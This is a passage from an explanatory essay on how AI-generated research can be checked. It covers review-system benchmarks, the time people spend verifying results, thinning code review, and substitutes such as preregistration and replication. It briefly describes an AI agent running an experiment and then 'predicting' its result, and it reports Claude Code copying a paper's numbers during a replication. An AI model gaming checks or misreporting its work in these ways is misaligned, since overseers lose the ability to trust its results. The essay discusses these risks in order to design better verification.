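Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested review systems on planted errors in eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. Both are well above the quarter to a third that human reviewers found in earlier trials, although those trials used different errors and papers. The improvement from combining models also makes correlated mistakes less of a concern, at least when the models come from different companies.

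All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The remaining text contained nothing false, so a reviewer had to notice what was absent. A reference would make this easy, since an equivalence checker reports any output that has no counterpart in the netlist.

These tests provide little information about false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, which take time to read. Some of the comments that did not match a planted error may have identified real faults in the originals, but nobody checked. Users of the reviewing tool that Nguyen and colleagues put online liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

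### How long checking takes

Few studies record how long people spend checking AI-made research. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The other 54% spent a quarter or less, so most of these scientists kept at least three-quarters of the time saved. But they estimated their own time, and the figures exclude anyone whom AI did not help.

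Checking someone else's work may be a bigger burden. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours. Its volunteer reviewers had about three weeks, and 26 papers received no review. Falck and colleagues paid researchers who had or were pursuing PhDs £150 each time they ranked three or six attempts to replicate a figure. By Amdahl's law, faster writing can speed up research only until checks like these take most of the time.

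A large volume of bad work can also make good work harder to find. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* mentions cURL, a widely used open-source program whose maintainer pays for reports of security flaws. In 2025, about a fifth of the reports came from AI, and the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%, so the maintainer had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw.

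### Twice as much code and no more reverts

One software company's experience suggests that review does not have to fail when output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had called for output to double. Active developers proposed an average of 21 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. In the study's main estimate, AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, and company-wide trends explain the rest.

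The company roughly doubled its output per developer, and human reviewers could not keep up. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that undid earlier work declined slightly, and no wave of obviously bad changes followed.

A revert happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. A fault that corrupts one invoice in a thousand may go unnoticed for years, and nobody has a reason to undo code that is merely hard to maintain. Developers can also fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more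 likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

The company was also an unusually favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories. But review has become thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

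Software also gets feedback that research may lack. Tests run on each change, and customers complain when a product breaks. If the honesty study is wrong, nothing crashes, and other researchers may build on it for years.

### What could take the checker's place

A prediction written down before the experiment is the closest thing to a reference that most studies can have. For the honesty study, the agent would fix the 500 questions beforehand, decide how to score "I don't know", and state which result would count against the method. This prevents it from trying many analyses and reporting only the best one. If a method has no effect, 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success.

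*OmniScientist* requires its agent to state such a failure condition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites an economics study in which reliability depended less on the model's ability than on how people and AI organized the work, including what they committed to in advance. But an AI agent can cheat more easily than a person, because it may be able to run the whole experiment in minutes and then "predict" the result. To catch this, the system would need to record every run. A correct prediction also does not show that the questions measure honesty.

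Independent replication protects against different mistakes. A second agent writes its own code from a description of the method and collects new answers, so a bug or invented number in the first study should not reappear. This is like using a second vendor's equivalence checker, and it offers less protection if both agents are copies of one model. The second agent also should not see the published result, because Claude Code copied numbers when it had the paper.

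A failed replication is often inconclusive. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that used language models. None of the studies with working code reproduced fully. The original results may have been wrong, or the papers may have left out details that the replicators needed.

The third substitute is to split research into pieces that someone can check. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that programs verify everything objective so human reviewers can concentrate on judgment. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system that turns research claims into tests a computer can run, and warns that passing these tests does not certify a claim.

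*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one step proposes specific errors in a solution and another tests each proposal repeatedly. Compared with a vote among models, this reduced the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46% on average. Like a counterexample from an equivalence checker, a confirmed error is useful because a person can verify it without understanding everything else. But if the search finds no error, the solution may still be wrong.

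Splitting the check works well for chips because the results for the pieces combine into a proof for the whole. If all the logic cones match and the registers start equal, the two designs behave the same. Research has no such theorem, so someone still has to judge how far results from a small model apply to a large one, and the pieces may share a hidden assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for dividing up a review solve neither problem, though they accept that splitting helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

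Researchers can test these substitutes before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use AI to look for them. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. Such tests need problems with known answers. They can show how often a checking method fails on those problems, but researchers would still have to judge whether it works as well on unanswered questions.
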